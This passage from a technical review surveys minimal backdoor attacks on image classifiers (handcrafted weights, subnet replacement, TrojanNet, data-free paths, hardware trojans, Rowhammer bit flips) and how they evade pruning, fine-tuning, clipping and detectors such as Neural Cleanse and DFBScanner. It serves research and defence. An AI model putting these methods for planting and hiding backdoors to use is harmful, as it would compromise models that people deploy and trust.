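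Guarding the neurons just before the last layer only partly protects the layers before them, although Hong and colleagues argue that it protects those layers too. The chosen neurons in an earlier layer also feed ordinary neurons, and gradients can reach the chosen neurons through those connections.

In the results above, five passes of fine-tuning reduced the attack's success by at most nine percentage points. Clean accuracy returned to its original level, so Hong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could fine-tune the model before handing it over. However, they fine-tuned on the test images, which they apparently also used to measure accuracy, so the recovery may be smaller on new images. They also concede that enough fine-tuning will always remove the backdoor, since the victim is then effectively training a new model.

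A defence called fine-pruning deletes units that have low activation on clean images, on the assumption that a backdoor is likely to use them. A guarded neuron is designed to have low activation on clean images, which protects it from fine-tuning but makes it an obvious candidate for pruning.

Hong and colleagues avoid this conflict by treating the convolutional and fully connected layers differently. In the convolutional layers, they edit filters that are active on clean images. After each edit, they check whether pruning would remove the filter before accuracy fell noticeably, and if so, they choose another filter. The quiet neurons are all in the fully connected layers, and the pruning test removed only convolutional filters. A defender who also pruned the fully connected layers would probably remove many guarded neurons with little loss of accuracy, since the attacker chose neurons that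 contribute little to it.

The results fit this explanation. Attack success after pruning was 89–96% on SVHN, where the attacker had edited the filters and checked them against pruning. This was higher than for comparable poisoned models. On CIFAR-10, where the attacker had left the filters alone and adapted the trigger, success was 81–90%, lower than for poisoned models. The attacker had no control over which filters carried that trigger, and some may have been easy to prune. Each dataset had only one network, so the difference could also have other causes.

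### Hiding among ordinary weights

The attacker avoids leaving outliers by never raising a weight above the largest one already in its layer. Hong and colleagues compared the weight distributions of handcrafted, clean and poisoned SVHN networks, layer by layer. They picked the handcrafted network with the largest share of edited weights, but all three distributions still looked like the same bell curve.

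An attacker can easily pass this test because it pools all the weights in a layer. Suppose the attacker raises the weights from 51 of 512 feature neurons to one of ten classes. That changes 1% of the weights in the classification layer but 10% of the weights for the target class. A defender who compares classes with each other is much more likely to notice the change.

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents DFBScanner, which computes several statistics for each class's weights and bias in the final layer and looks for a class that stands out. The average alone isn't reliable. In one poisoned ResNet-18, the average weight into the target class was not clearly raised, but the upper quartile was the highest of any class. The scanner detected 97.17% of more than 5,000 backdoored models, including some made by bit flips or direct weight editing,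 and falsely flagged 0.95% of clean models. It takes about a millisecond per model and needs no images. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoor detection, also describes distinctive weight patterns as a common sign of a backdoor.

The last step of handcrafting raises the weights that DFBScanner examines, so an attacker would have to adapt to evade it. One option would be to make the chosen neurons more active on triggered images and raise their outgoing weights less. The product of activation and weight would be the same, but more of the change would be in earlier layers, which the scanner doesn't examine.

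Keeping every weight below the layer's maximum only partly protects the backdoor from clipping, a defence that caps large weights. The attacker pushes many edited weights close to the maximum, so they are among the first that clipping reduces. When Hong and colleagues clipped weights until clean accuracy fell by 5%, the backdoor's success rate fell as low as 86%. It stayed at 98% or more when they used random noise that reduced accuracy by the same amount.

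Other defences try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse does this for each class and flags the model if one class's trigger is unusually small. On MNIST, Hong and colleagues cut its detection rate to 10% or less by using a checkerboard larger than 12 × 12 pixels, about 18% of the image. With an 8 × 8 pattern, they escaped detection completely by accepting a 93% attack success rate, but with the usual 4 × 4 pattern, they had to give up almost half of the attack's success. An attacker who poisons the training data could also change the trigger and success rate in these ways.

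Hong and colleagues also ran a different reconstruction test, which is more informative about the edited weights. They used gradient descent to search fully connected networks for other 4 × 4 patterns that would set off the backdoor. The patterns they found worked on only 13% of CIFAR-10 images and 18–19% of SVHN images, far less than in poisoned models. They believe handcrafting avoids creating unintended triggers, but such triggers may exist and the search may be unable to find them. The guarded neurons are inactive on a clean image, so a search that starts there gets no gradient from the backdoor's path.

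Hong and colleagues don't think any defence can stop every handcrafted backdoor, because an attacker who knows the defence can design around it. They compare the problem to finding hidden malicious code in a compiled program, which no automatic tool can do in general. The analogy doesn't rule out defences that make backdoors harder to build or less effective. They also found a possible weakness in handcrafted backdoors. A defender who knows the trigger can measure how sharply the loss curves around the model's weights on clean and triggered images. Handcrafted models normally pass this test, but in most cases fine-tuning them first made them look more like poisoned ones. In the longer term, they suggest that whoever trains a model should prove cryptographically that they followed the agreed procedure, though they say this isn't yet practical for large networks.

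### Few units or a lasting backdoor

There are good reasons to expect a backdoor that uses more units to last longer. In the worked example, the backdoor survived the loss of two neurons out of ten, whereas a backdoor with one neuron fails as soon as a defender deletes it. Random noise also does less damage to a larger group. If $m$ neurons with activation $a$ each have a weight $w$ to the target logit, they add $mwa$ to it. Independent noise with standard deviation $\epsilon$ on each weight changes this sum by about $\sqrt{m}\,\epsilon a$, so the ratio of signal to noise is

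$$\frac{mwa}{\sqrt{m}\,\epsilon a} = \sqrt{m}\,\frac{w}{\epsilon}$$

An attacker who can't raise $w$ without creating an outlier can still increase this ratio by using more neurons. Going from one neuron to 25 makes the ratio five times larger.

But extra units help only if the defence doesn't remove them all at once. A defender who prunes neurons that are silent on clean images removes fifty such guarded neurons as easily as one. The attacker needs units that don't share an obvious property, which is harder than using more of them. Hong and colleagues never vary the number of neurons alone, so their experiments don't show how much of the backdoor's durability comes from that number and how much from the guard bias or the choice of filters.

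*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Koffas and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence that spreading a backdoor through the network helps it survive defences. The paper tested 12 attacks against 17 defences and found that even attacks with well-hidden triggers tend to leave a few prominent neurons, which pruning and fine-tuning can target. Its own attack, Grond, repeatedly weakens the most prominent neurons during backdoor training, which forces the backdoor to spread. Grond resisted four pruning and five fine-tuning defences better than the other 12 attacks. Adding the same step to other attacks made most of them more durable too.

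Xu and colleagues also criticise handcrafted backdoors and the bit-flip attacks for not considering such defences comprehensively. This is a little harsh on handcrafted backdoors, because Hong and colleagues designed theirs to withstand fine-tuning and pruning, though they tested only basic versions of both. Newer defences look for channels that could strongly amplify small input changes, or for neurons with unusually large weights, and scaling up a path from layer to layer could produce either.

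An attacker can also make a backdoor more durable without adding units. In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024), the attacker trains a poisoned network so that small changes to its weights have little effect on the backdoor. The backdoor then survives pruning better than one in an ordinary poisoned model.

For attacks on memory, this kind of durability matters much less, because reloading the model file removes the backdoor however many units it uses.

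## Subnet replacement and single-neuron paths: one unit in every layer

Handcrafted backdoors use dozens of neurons in each layer, and those neurons keep many of their links to the rest of the network. An attacker can also build a path from pixel to label with only one neuron per layer and disconnect it from the rest of the network. If the network has no shortcuts between layers, no path can be narrower, because a signal has to pass through at least one neuron in every layer. We don't know the corresponding minimum for the number of changed weights.

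TrojanNN and the bit-flip attacks rely on the victim's own layers to detect the trigger. In all but the last of the attacks below, the attacker also supplies the detector.

### Replacing a chain of channels

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, call their method subnet replacement. The attacker first trains a tiny network with the same layers as the victim's, but usually with only one channel in each and a single number as output. This network, $f$, is the trigger detector. It should output 0 for a clean image $x$ and a large value $a$, such as 20, for the same image with the trigger, $T(x)$. Training minimises the average of

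$$f(x)^2 + \mu\,\big(f(T(x)) - a\big)^2$$

where $\mu$ sets how much missed triggers matter compared with false alarms.

The attacker then picks one channel in each layer of the victim network to form a chain, and replaces the weights between these channels with the detector's. The attacker also zeroes the weights from other channels into the chain, so the detector computes exactly what it computed in training, and the weights from the chain to other channels, so the detector doesn't disturb the rest of the network. Finally, the attacker gives the last channel in the chain a weight of 1 to the target logit and 0 to the other logits. The chain adds about 20 to the target logit for a triggered image and almost nothing for a clean one.

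The attacker needs to know only the victim's architecture, not its weights, and can reuse one detector in every network with that architecture. The backdoor is therefore narrow regardless of what the victim has learned.

Qi and colleagues put the detector at less than 0.05% of VGG-16's capacity, but isolating it from the rest of the network requires changing many more weights. The usual version of VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 has 13 convolutional layers of 64 to 512 channels. A chain of one channel per layer has about 135 filter weights, and isolating it means setting roughly 70,000 others to zero, or 0.5% of the network's 14.7 million. OneFlip, by comparison, changes one weight. In the first layer, the chain's single channel still contains 1,024 neurons on a 32 × 32 image.

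### Why wide networks lose little

Each row of the table gives the median of ten attacks. The CIFAR-10 attacks are on ten separately trained networks, while the ImageNet attacks use ten random choices of channels in one network.

| Dataset | Network | Attack success | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 100.00% | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-40 | 99.66% | 0.64 |
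| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 99.74% | 3.45 |
| CIFAR-10 | MobileNet-V2 | 99.65% | 9.37 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 99.92% | 1.28 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 100.00% | 5.68 |
| ImageNet | MobileNet-V2 | 99.91% | 13.56 |

The success rate hardly varies, as one would expect of a detector that works independently of its host, but clean accuracy varies a lot. False alarms can cause some of the loss, but the network also loses whatever the replaced channels did, which matters more in a narrow network. One channel is 1.6% of the narrowest layer in VGG-16 and 0.2% of the widest. ResNet-110, in its standard design, has only 16 channels in its early layers. Its shortcuts add a channel's earlier values to its later ones, so the chain has to stay in the same channel on both sides of each shortcut, and the attacker in effect removes one of the 16 channels from that whole part of the network.

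Some networks lost much more accuracy than the median. One of the ten ResNet-110 networks fell from 93.3% clean accuracy to 27.9%, and two others lost more than 20 points. An attacker who knows only the architecture can't tell which channels are important, but one with some test images could try several chains and keep the one that lowers accuracy least. In ResNet-101, the ten randomly chosen chains lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 18.4 points.

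A detector one channel wide can recognise a fixed patch, but harder triggers need more channels. To make the backdoor work on photographs of scenes containing a real trigger, Qi and colleagues used two channels per layer and trained the detector on patches that varied in angle, size and brightness. The backdoor succeeded on 75% of 28 photographs, and VGG-16's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73.4% to 67.2%. They also tried a photo filter over the whole image as the trigger. Even with three channels per layer, a version that succeeded 92% of the time lowered clean accuracy by ten points, and one that lowered it by about three points succeeded only 18% of the time.

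### TrojanNet: adding a detector instead of making room for one

An attacker who can enlarge the network doesn't have to sacrifice any of its channels. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2020) leave every original weight unchanged and attach a separate module of 32 neurons, in four layers of eight. The module, which they call TrojanNet (unrelated to TrojanNN), is about 0.01% of the size of VGG-16.

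It reads only the 16 pixels of a fixed 4 × 4 square. A trigger is a pattern of 5 black and 11 white pixels, which allows 4,368 different triggers, enough to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own. Tang and colleagues train the module to recognise these patterns and to output zeros for everything else, including random patches of real photographs. A final layer merges the module's output $y_{\text{trojan}}$ with the original network's class probabilities $y_{\text{original}}$:

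$$y = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\alpha\, y_{\text{trojan}} + (1-\alpha)\, y_{\text{original}}}{\tau}\right)$$

The attacker chooses $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.7 and the module recognises a trigger, it gives the target class a probability close to 1, which contributes nearly 0.7, while the original network can contribute at most 0.3 to any class. Without a trigger, the module contributes nothing and the original network's ranking of the classes is unchanged. Dividing by $\tau$, which Tang and colleagues set to 0.1, offsets the loss of confidence caused by the weighting.

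The attack succeeded on 100% of triggered images without reducing clean accuracy. TrojanNet alters none of the model's existing weights, so counting altered weights would miss the backdoor. But anyone who compares the model with its published design will find extra neurons and a direct link from the pixels to the output. Subnet replacement hides a similar detector inside the existing design, but the model loses the channels that the detector replaces.

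### A path written down without training

Qi and colleagues train their detector on images. In *Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (2024), Cao, Jia and colleagues instead pick one neuron in each layer before the output (one filter in a convolutional layer) and calculate its parameters directly, without images or training.

They start in the first layer, where they set the neuron's weights to zero for every pixel outside the trigger. The weights $w_n$ on the trigger's own pixels can stay as they are, because the trigger adapts to them. A pixel with a positive weight gets the highest possible brightness, 1, and any other pixel gets the lowest, 0. No other pattern $\delta$ gives the neuron a larger input. The bias then lowers this maximum to a small positive number $\lambda$, usually 0.1. Since any departure from the trigger can only reduce the input, the neuron's output for an image $x$ is

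$$s_1(x) = \max\!\Big(0,\; \lambda - \sum_n |w_n|\,|x_n - \delta_n|\Big)$$

where the sum runs over the trigger's pixels. An illustration by Cao and colleagues has a 3 × 3 filter whose positive weights add up to 2.4 and whose negative weights add up to −1.3. The trigger is white under the positive weights and black under the negative ones, so it gives 2.4, and a bias of −2.3 leaves 0.1. A plain grey patch of brightness 0.5 gives 1.2 − 0.65 − 2.3 = −1.75, which leaves the neuron silent. The match has to be very close. If the black pixel with a weight of −0.9 brightens to just 0.12, the input drops below zero.

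In each later layer, the chosen neuron ignores everything except the chosen neuron before it, whose output it multiplies by $\gamma$. In a convolutional layer, this means a filter with a single non-zero weight in the middle. The response stays in one place as it moves through these layers, so the signal crosses roughly one neuron in each, even though the attacker has edited a whole channel. At the end, the path adds to the target logit and subtracts the same amount from every other logit. Cao and colleagues choose $\gamma$ to make this amount 100:

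$$\lambda\,\gamma^{L-1} = 100$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. In a 16-layer network, $\gamma$ is only about 1.6. In the two-layer network they used for handwritten digits, it is 1,000, which would be a very conspicuous weight.

The attack succeeded on every triggered image in all ten combinations of network and dataset. It lowered clean accuracy by at most one point on four small-image datasets and by about 2.7 points on ImageNet. Even a 2 × 2 trigger had a 100% success rate. As a control, Cao and colleagues optimised a pattern to fool the unmodified network under the same conditions, and it succeeded on only 9.84% of images, about the chance rate for ten classes. The attack's success therefore comes almost entirely from the changed weights, whereas in several of the bit-flip attacks the trigger alone accounted for half or more of the success.

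### What the theorems on accuracy, detection and removal assume

Cao and colleagues prove that several kinds of defence can neither detect nor remove their backdoor. The proofs all rest on one condition, that the images involved don't activate the path:

$$\sum_n |w_n|\,|x_n - \delta_n| \ge \lambda$$

The theorem on accuracy is that, for such an image, the backdoored network gives exactly the same output as a network with the path's neurons deleted. It doesn't prove that deleting the neurons is harmless, though Cao and colleagues argue that this is likely because there are so few of them. It also doesn't establish how often clean images meet the condition, which has to be measured. Across the ten combinations, Cao and colleagues made 185,260 checks with clean test images, and only one image activated a path. Nearly all of the lost accuracy must therefore come from deleting the neurons, as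 most of it seems to in subnet replacement.

They also calculate that a random patch has at most a 3 in a billion chance of matching a 4 × 4 trigger with weights of at least 1 and $\lambda = 1$, if every pixel is independent and equally likely to have any brightness. Neighbouring pixels in real images are far from independent, so the test counts are better evidence.

The detection results apply to a defender who examines only the network's outputs or how they respond to small changes in the pixels. On images that don't activate the path, both are the same as for the network without the path, which has no backdoor. The theorem covers Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs triggers, only if none of the altered images it tries activates the path. That is likely, because an inactive path doesn't indicate which direction to search. Neural Cleanse detected none of five backdoored networks.

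Someone who inspects the weights is not restricted in this way and can see the path's conspicuous runs of zeros. Cao and colleagues suggest counting the zeros as a possible defence. They then evade this defence by replacing the zeros with small random numbers, which keeps the success rate at 100% and lowers accuracy by less than one point. But the theorems no longer hold for the modified path.

The theorem on removal concerns fine-tuning. Every neuron on the path is silent, which protects the whole path just as the guard bias protects handcrafted neurons. The same exception applies for training methods that shrink all weights. In practice, the backdoor survived 50 passes over the whole MNIST training set.

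Because the path is inactive on clean images, it is also vulnerable to pruning, as guarded neurons are. Cao and colleagues avoid this by giving the first neuron huge random weights, with a standard deviation of 4,000. Clean images then activate the path too, but triggered images activate it far more strongly. This version survived pruning, but it no longer meets the condition the proofs depend on, and a defender looking for large weights should easily notice values in the thousands.

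Two other defences, I-BAU and PatchCleanser, had some effect. I-BAU retrains the network to resist the most damaging triggers it can find. It reduced the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 10%, but also cut accuracy on clean images from 80% to 19%. PatchCleanser covers different parts of each image and compares the resulting predictions. It reduced a small trigger's success rate to chance, but failed when the attacker put the same trigger in two places.

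In a direct comparison on CIFAR-10, the single-neuron path survived defenses better than the handcrafted backdoor of Hong and colleagues, which uses many neurons. After fine-tuning, the path's success rate was 100% and the handcrafted backdoor's was 88%. After pruning combined with fine-tuning, the rates were 100% and 84%. This is some evidence against the expectation that a backdoor with more units lasts longer, but the comparison is limited because Cao and colleagues adapted their own attack to pruning. The path also still fails if a defender deletes any one of its neurons.

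### How likely a neuron is to stay silent

A neuron that detects a pattern in raw pixels stays inactive on clean images because the pattern is rare. A neuron that reads the feature layer can stay inactive for a geometric reason, which *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, 2021) states as a theorem. The attacker in that paper wants one specially made image to get a chosen label, and relies on the victim's own layers to compute the features. This is less than a full backdoor, but the theorem gives the probability of meeting one of a backdoor's two requirements, which is to leave the classifier's output on clean images unchanged.

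The feature layer turns each image into a list of $n$ numbers, which we can treat as an arrow in $n$-dimensional space. Suppose the attacker knows an upper limit on the length of these arrows and rescales them so that none is longer than 1. The attacker picks a direction at random, searches for an image whose arrow $x'$ points that way, and adds one neuron:

$$\text{output}(x) = D\,\max\!\Big(0,\; \kappa\Big[\langle x, x'\rangle - \tfrac{1+\gamma}{2}\,\|x'\|^2\Big]\Big)$$

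The product $\langle x, x'\rangle$ measures how far the arrow $x$ extends in the direction of $x'$. For the trigger image, it equals $\|x'\|^2$, which is above the threshold because $\gamma$ here is a number the attacker sets between 0 and 1. The constants $D$ and $\kappa$ make the output as large as the attacker needs. The neuron outputs exactly zero for any image whose arrow doesn't extend far enough in the direction of $x'$.

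Now suppose the owner tests the network on at most $M$ images that the attacker has never seen. If the attacker can find an image for the chosen direction exactly, and its arrow has length $\delta$, the attack succeeds without changing the output for any of the owner's images with a probability of at least

$$1 - M\,\frac{\Gamma(n/2)}{2\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\big((n+1)/2\big)}\;\frac{\big(1-(\gamma\delta)^2\big)^{(n-1)/2}}{\gamma\delta}$$

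$\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The bound on the risk of discovery grows in proportion to the number of test images and shrinks exponentially with the dimension of the feature space. With 1,000 test images and $\gamma\delta = 0.9$, the formula guarantees nothing in 5 dimensions, but the chance of failure is at most 8% in 10 dimensions and at most about 1 in 70,000 in 20 dimensions.

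The reason is that random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. With these settings, a test image can activate the neuron only if its arrow lies within about 26 degrees of the attacker's direction. In two dimensions, 14% of all directions are that close to a given arrow. In three dimensions, 5% are, and in 20 dimensions, fewer than 2 in 100 million. Each test image rules out only the directions that close to its own arrow, so 1,000 images rule out at most 1,000 times that share. This holds however the owner's images are distributed, because the attacker chooses the direction at random.

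*On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, Higham and Gorban, 2020) gave an earlier version of the theorem, in which the guaranteed success probability could not exceed $1 - M/2^n$. The newer bound can approach 1 in any fixed dimension if the attacker brings $\gamma\delta$ close to 1, but this requires larger weights because the margin between the trigger and the threshold shrinks.

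The hardest assumption to meet is that the attacker can find an image for whatever direction comes up. Feature activations are never negative in most networks, and many are zero, so the attacker can't reach much of the space. The relevant $n$ is the number of dimensions in which the attacker can move. The attacker must also land close to the chosen point. In an example with 200 dimensions and 2,500 test images, the guaranteed success rate is 95.6% if the attacker misses the point by 1% of its length, but 10.5% for a miss of 5%, and at 10% the bound guarantees nothing. Tyukin and colleagues prove a more forgiving bound for test images drawn at random from a well-spread distribution, which still guarantees 88.6% for a miss of 10%.

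### Feature dimension and width in practice

Tyukin and colleagues tried the attack on a handwritten-digit classifier with 200 features. They counted an attack as successful only if the trigger image got the chosen label and the new neuron had no effect on any of the roughly 2,500 test images. Adding a neuron worked in 20 of 20 attempts. When they confined the attack to fewer feature dimensions, it worked in 10 of 20. It worked in all 20 again when they moved the trigger's features twice as far from those of an ordinary image, in line with the theorem's dependence on $\delta$.

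A CIFAR-10 network was a harder test because an average image activates only about nine of the 128 neurons in its feature layer. The attack still succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, with 1,000 test images. The theorem gives no guarantee with so few dimensions and these settings, so its bound is very conservative. The results also show why a layer's width can be a poor guide to its effective dimension. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) later reported that a similar measure of dimension predicts how easily an attacker can hide edits in language models.

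The theorem covers an added neuron. An attacker who wants to keep the architecture unchanged has to overwrite an existing neuron, and the network must still work without the original. Tyukin and colleagues chose the neuron whose outgoing weights had the smallest sum of absolute values. In the digit network, overwriting it worked in 17 of 20 attempts.

To test the effect of width, they trained 100 networks at each of several widths of the attacked layer and removed one neuron from each. With 400 neurons in the layer, removing the neuron with the smallest outgoing weights changed no answers on the test images in over 90% of networks. With 10 neurons, the same was true in over 60%. When removal did change some answers, it changed fewer than 0.3% of them in networks with 100 or 400 neurons in the layer, but the damage could be much worse in narrower ones. In the CIFAR-10 network, the attacker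 could have removed any one of 85 of the 128 neurons without changing any answers.

A wide layer therefore helps the attacker because it is more likely to have a neuron to spare, and it may also have enough active dimensions for a new neuron to go unnoticed. Tyukin and colleagues recommend pruning redundant neurons and using deeper, narrower networks, which should make these attacks harder but may not stop them. Subnet replacement still worked on the narrow MobileNet-V2, though it greatly reduced clean accuracy. Tyukin and colleagues also suggest a simpler defence, which is to compare a hash of the weights with one from a trusted copy. This reveals any change, however few units it involves.

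## Hardware trojans and real memory faults: small changes the attacker cannot place freely

Comparing hashes exposes any change to the stored weights, but an attacker can also leave the weights alone and alter the chip that does the arithmetic. The alteration has to fit into a circuit, which limits how many neurons or weights it can affect. Attackers who flip bits in memory are limited by the faults in a real memory chip, which occur only in certain places and often several close together. OneFlip and SOLEFLIP need only one flip, but that exact bit must flip and no other.

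### Altering neurons in the circuit

Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, consider an attacker in the supply chain of a chip with a built-in trained network. The attacker knows the weights but has no training or test data. The attacker adds a small circuit that detects one chosen image and then changes the outputs of a few neurons in one layer, leaving all the weights unchanged.

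Because the trigger is a single image, this is less than a full backdoor, like the stealth attacks of Tyukin and colleagues.

To choose the neurons, Clements and Lao run the image through the network and calculate how strongly each neuron in the layer affects each class. They change the output of the neuron that most weakens the current class and strengthens the target class, then recalculate and repeat until the label changes. The search is greedy, so a smaller set might also work.

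Their headline figure, 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth layer of a digit classifier, is for an attacker who will accept any wrong label. Getting a chosen label took 0.39%. The table shows the attack with a chosen label and an ordinary test image as the trigger. The numbers of altered neurons are calculated from the percentages and the layer sizes.

| Network | Layer | Neurons in the layer | Share altered | Number altered | Success |
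|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2 | 31,360 | 0.06% | 19 | 98% |
| Digits | 5 | 5,880 | 0.39% | 23 | 99% |
| Digits | 6 | 150 | 1.83% | 3 | 100% |
| Digits | 7 (output) | 10 | 22.17% | 2 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 50,176 | 0.53% | 266 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 1,024 | 0.90% | 9 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 180 | 2.11% | 4 | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 (output) | 10 | 29.30% | 3 | 97% |

The percentages are highest at the output, where the attacker alters the fewest neurons, so the percentage of a layer's neurons altered is a poor way to compare attacks on different layers.

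The number of neurons the attacker must alter also depends on how much the attacker can change each one's output. Clements and Lao compared networks whose neurons have no upper limit on their output with networks whose neurons stay between −1 and 1. With random images as triggers, the attack on the fifth layer of the digit classifier took about 5 neurons when outputs had no upper limit and about 89 when they stayed between −1 and 1. OneFlip relies on the same trade-off when it uses a strong activation to make up for a modest weight.

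The altered networks gave the same answers as the originals on all the test images, as expected, because the added circuit does nothing until the chosen image appears. The neuron counts leave out the detector, which has to recognise the pattern of activations that the image produces in the preceding layer. Clements and Lao only sketch possible circuits for the detector, so they don't measure how large the whole alteration would be.

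### Replacing a few weights inside an accelerator

In *Evil from Within*, Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2023) built a hardware trojan into a commercial accelerator, a chip component that speeds up neural networks. The trojan stores a short list of weights and uses them in place of some of the model's own. Each extra weight makes the circuit larger, so they looked for a "minimal backdoor" that replaces as few weights as possible.

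Their target was a VGG-16 network that recognises German traffic signs. They wanted it to classify stop signs bearing a trigger as right-of-way signs. For the optimisation, they used 30 photographs of stop signs that they had taken themselves. A backdoor that only has to work on stop signs is probably easier to build than one that has to work on every class.

As in TrojanNN, the trigger excites one neuron. Warnecke and colleagues choose the neuron whose activation responds most to changes in the trigger's pixels. They then freeze every layer except the last and look for a change $\delta$ to the last layer's weights that minimises

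$$L_{\text{clean}}(\theta+\delta) + L_{\text{trigger}}(\theta+\delta) + \lambda \lVert\delta\rVert_p$$

The last term penalises changes to the weights. With $p=0$ it counts the changed weights, however large the changes are, and with $p=1$ it adds up the sizes of the changes. Even with the penalty, some of the changes contribute little. Warnecke and colleagues therefore apply them one at a time, largest first, and stop when the attack success rate reaches 90%. This table gives the number of changed weights at that point:

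| Trigger's share of the image | No penalty | Penalty on total size ($p=1$) | Penalty on number ($p=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,339 | 617 | 139 |
| 2.25% | 1,092 | 80 | 13 |
| 4% | 87 | 63 | 3 |
| 6.25% | 60 | 7 | 2 |

Enlarging the trigger reduces the count about as much as adding the penalty does. They also attacked the public face network that Liu and colleagues had used for TrojanNN. With $p=1$ and a trigger covering 7% of the image, changing five of the more than ten million weights in the last layer was enough.

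The backdoors that change the fewest weights change many more stored integers after quantization. With $p=0$, the search makes a few very large changes, and the quantizer sets its step from the range of weights in the layer. Suppose the weights run from −0.5 to 0.5 and the quantizer divides this range into 255 steps of about 0.004. If the attacker raises one weight to 1.5, the range doubles and so does the step. An untouched weight of 0.2 goes from about 51 steps to about 25, so its stored integer changes too. In the traffic-sign network, the two-weight backdoor changed 43,739 stored integers, nearly the whole last layer. The seven-weight backdoor found with $p=1$ changed only seven, because its changes were too small to affect the range.

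But those seven weights no longer gave 90% success on the accelerator. The success rate was 78.15% with 30 weights and levelled off at around 83% from about 40. Clean accuracy stayed near 94%, about the same as the quantized model without a backdoor. Warnecke and colleagues settled on 30 weights, which they give as 0.069% of the parameters. That appears to be a share of the last layer, which has 1,024 × 43 = 44,032 weights, so the share of the whole network would be far smaller.

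### One flip per memory page

An attacker who flips bits in memory doesn't have to fit anything into a circuit, but can't choose the bits freely. In *Toward Realistic Backdoor Injection Attacks on DNNs using Rowhammer* (2021), later retitled *Don't Knock!*, Tol, Islam and colleagues found that only 0.036% of the memory cells on the chip they tested could flip.

Computers divide memory into pages, here of 4,096 bytes or 32,768 bits, and each page on this chip had about 34 faulty cells. A backdoor needs faults at particular positions within a page. If there are $N$ pages, each with $n$ faulty cells among $S$ bits, the chance that at least one page has faults at $k$ given positions is

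$$1-\left(1-\prod_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{n-i}{S-i}\right)^{N}$$

Among the 32,768 memory pages that Tol and colleagues examined, the chance of finding one with faulty cells at every required position is practically 100% for one position, 3% for two and 0.003% for three. The real odds are lower, because a faulty cell usually flips in only one direction. So they designed their attack to need at most one flip in any page.

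This rules out attacks that put all their flips into the classification layer. A page holds 4,096 8-bit weights, and ResNet-20's classification layer fits into one page. Tol and colleagues ran TBT on this network and reached 95.43% success with 44 flips. When they kept only the one flip that was possible on their chip, success fell below 5%.

An attacker can't simply build an unrestricted backdoor and trim it afterwards. Tol and colleagues trained all the weights of a ResNet-18 on clean and triggered images, and the attack succeeded 99.88% of the time. They then restored some weights to their original values, starting with those that had the smallest gradients. Restoring 1% of the weights cut the success rate to 76.11%, and restoring half cut it to 34.15%. This backdoor depended on many small changes, although the same network can hold one made with far fewer.

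Their own method therefore applies the limit during the search. The attacker chooses the number of flips in advance and divides the network's weights into that many groups of consecutive whole pages. The method picks the weight with the largest gradient in each group, then trains these weights and the trigger together, leaving the other weights unchanged.

Training may change several bits of a weight, so the method periodically keeps only the change to the most significant of them. Suppose training moves a 4-bit weight from 13 to 10, or from 1101 to 1010 in binary. Three bits differ, and keeping only the highest change gives 1001, which is 9. The loss jumps at each rounding and then falls again as training adapts to the rounded weights.

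Flipping ten of ResNet-20's 2.2 million bits gave the attack a 94.62% success rate and lowered clean accuracy from 91.78% to 91.24%. The chip had a suitable fault for each flip, and the 2021 paper reports the same figures for the attack on real memory.

The network fills 69 pages, so the ten flips are about six or seven pages apart. At most one can be in the classification layer, which leaves at least nine in the convolutional layers. The method imposes some of this spread. The hardware only prevents two flips from sharing a page, so it would allow all ten in neighbouring pages. The result shows that a backdoor can consist of a few scattered changes, but not that they have to be so far apart.

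The attack used more bit flips on larger networks. It used 99 on ResNet-18 and succeeded 95.26% of the time, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. It used 1,475 on ResNet-50 with ImageNet and succeeded 90.32% of the time, but clean accuracy fell by nearly seven points. The attacker sets the number of flips beforehand, so fewer might have been enough.

The ResNet-18 result also helps explain why ProFlip reached only 73.7% success with 111 flips when Chen and colleagues kept it away from that network's classification weights. Tol and colleagues did much better with nearly all of their 99 flips in earlier layers, so ProFlip's main obstacles were probably its greedy search and fixed trigger.

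### Flips the attacker did not want

Allowing one flip per page still assumes that the page's other faulty cells do not flip, but in practice several usually do. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested earlier attacks on three memory chips and included these unwanted flips. Faults appeared in 7% of pages on the first chip, 37% on the second and 61% on the third.

OneFlip did well on the first chip when the target was a full-precision ResNet-20 with 90.21% clean accuracy. On the second chip, its success rate was 83.2% and clean accuracy fell to 77.7%. On the third, the figures were 66.7% and 64.2%. With VGG-16, clean accuracy fell from 93.34% to between 52.5% and 75.2%. The backdoor needs only one flip, but on these chips the network received more. A stray flip in an exponent can make a weight enormous, so the unwanted flips can do far more damage than the planned one.

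Roy and colleagues also tested Tol and colleagues' attack on 8-bit networks. For VGG-16 on the second chip, the attack planned 112 flips, one in each of 112 pages, but the network received 3,409. Clean accuracy was still about 92%, which fits the earlier finding that most random flips in integer weights have little effect.

The attack success rate was only about 63%, although Tol and colleagues had reported 90.85% for VGG-16. The unwanted flips probably aren't the main cause of the gap, since success was almost the same on the first chip, where the network received only 539 flips. The two papers used separately trained networks, and the attack may not have transferred well to the new one.

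### Backdoors fitted to one memory chip

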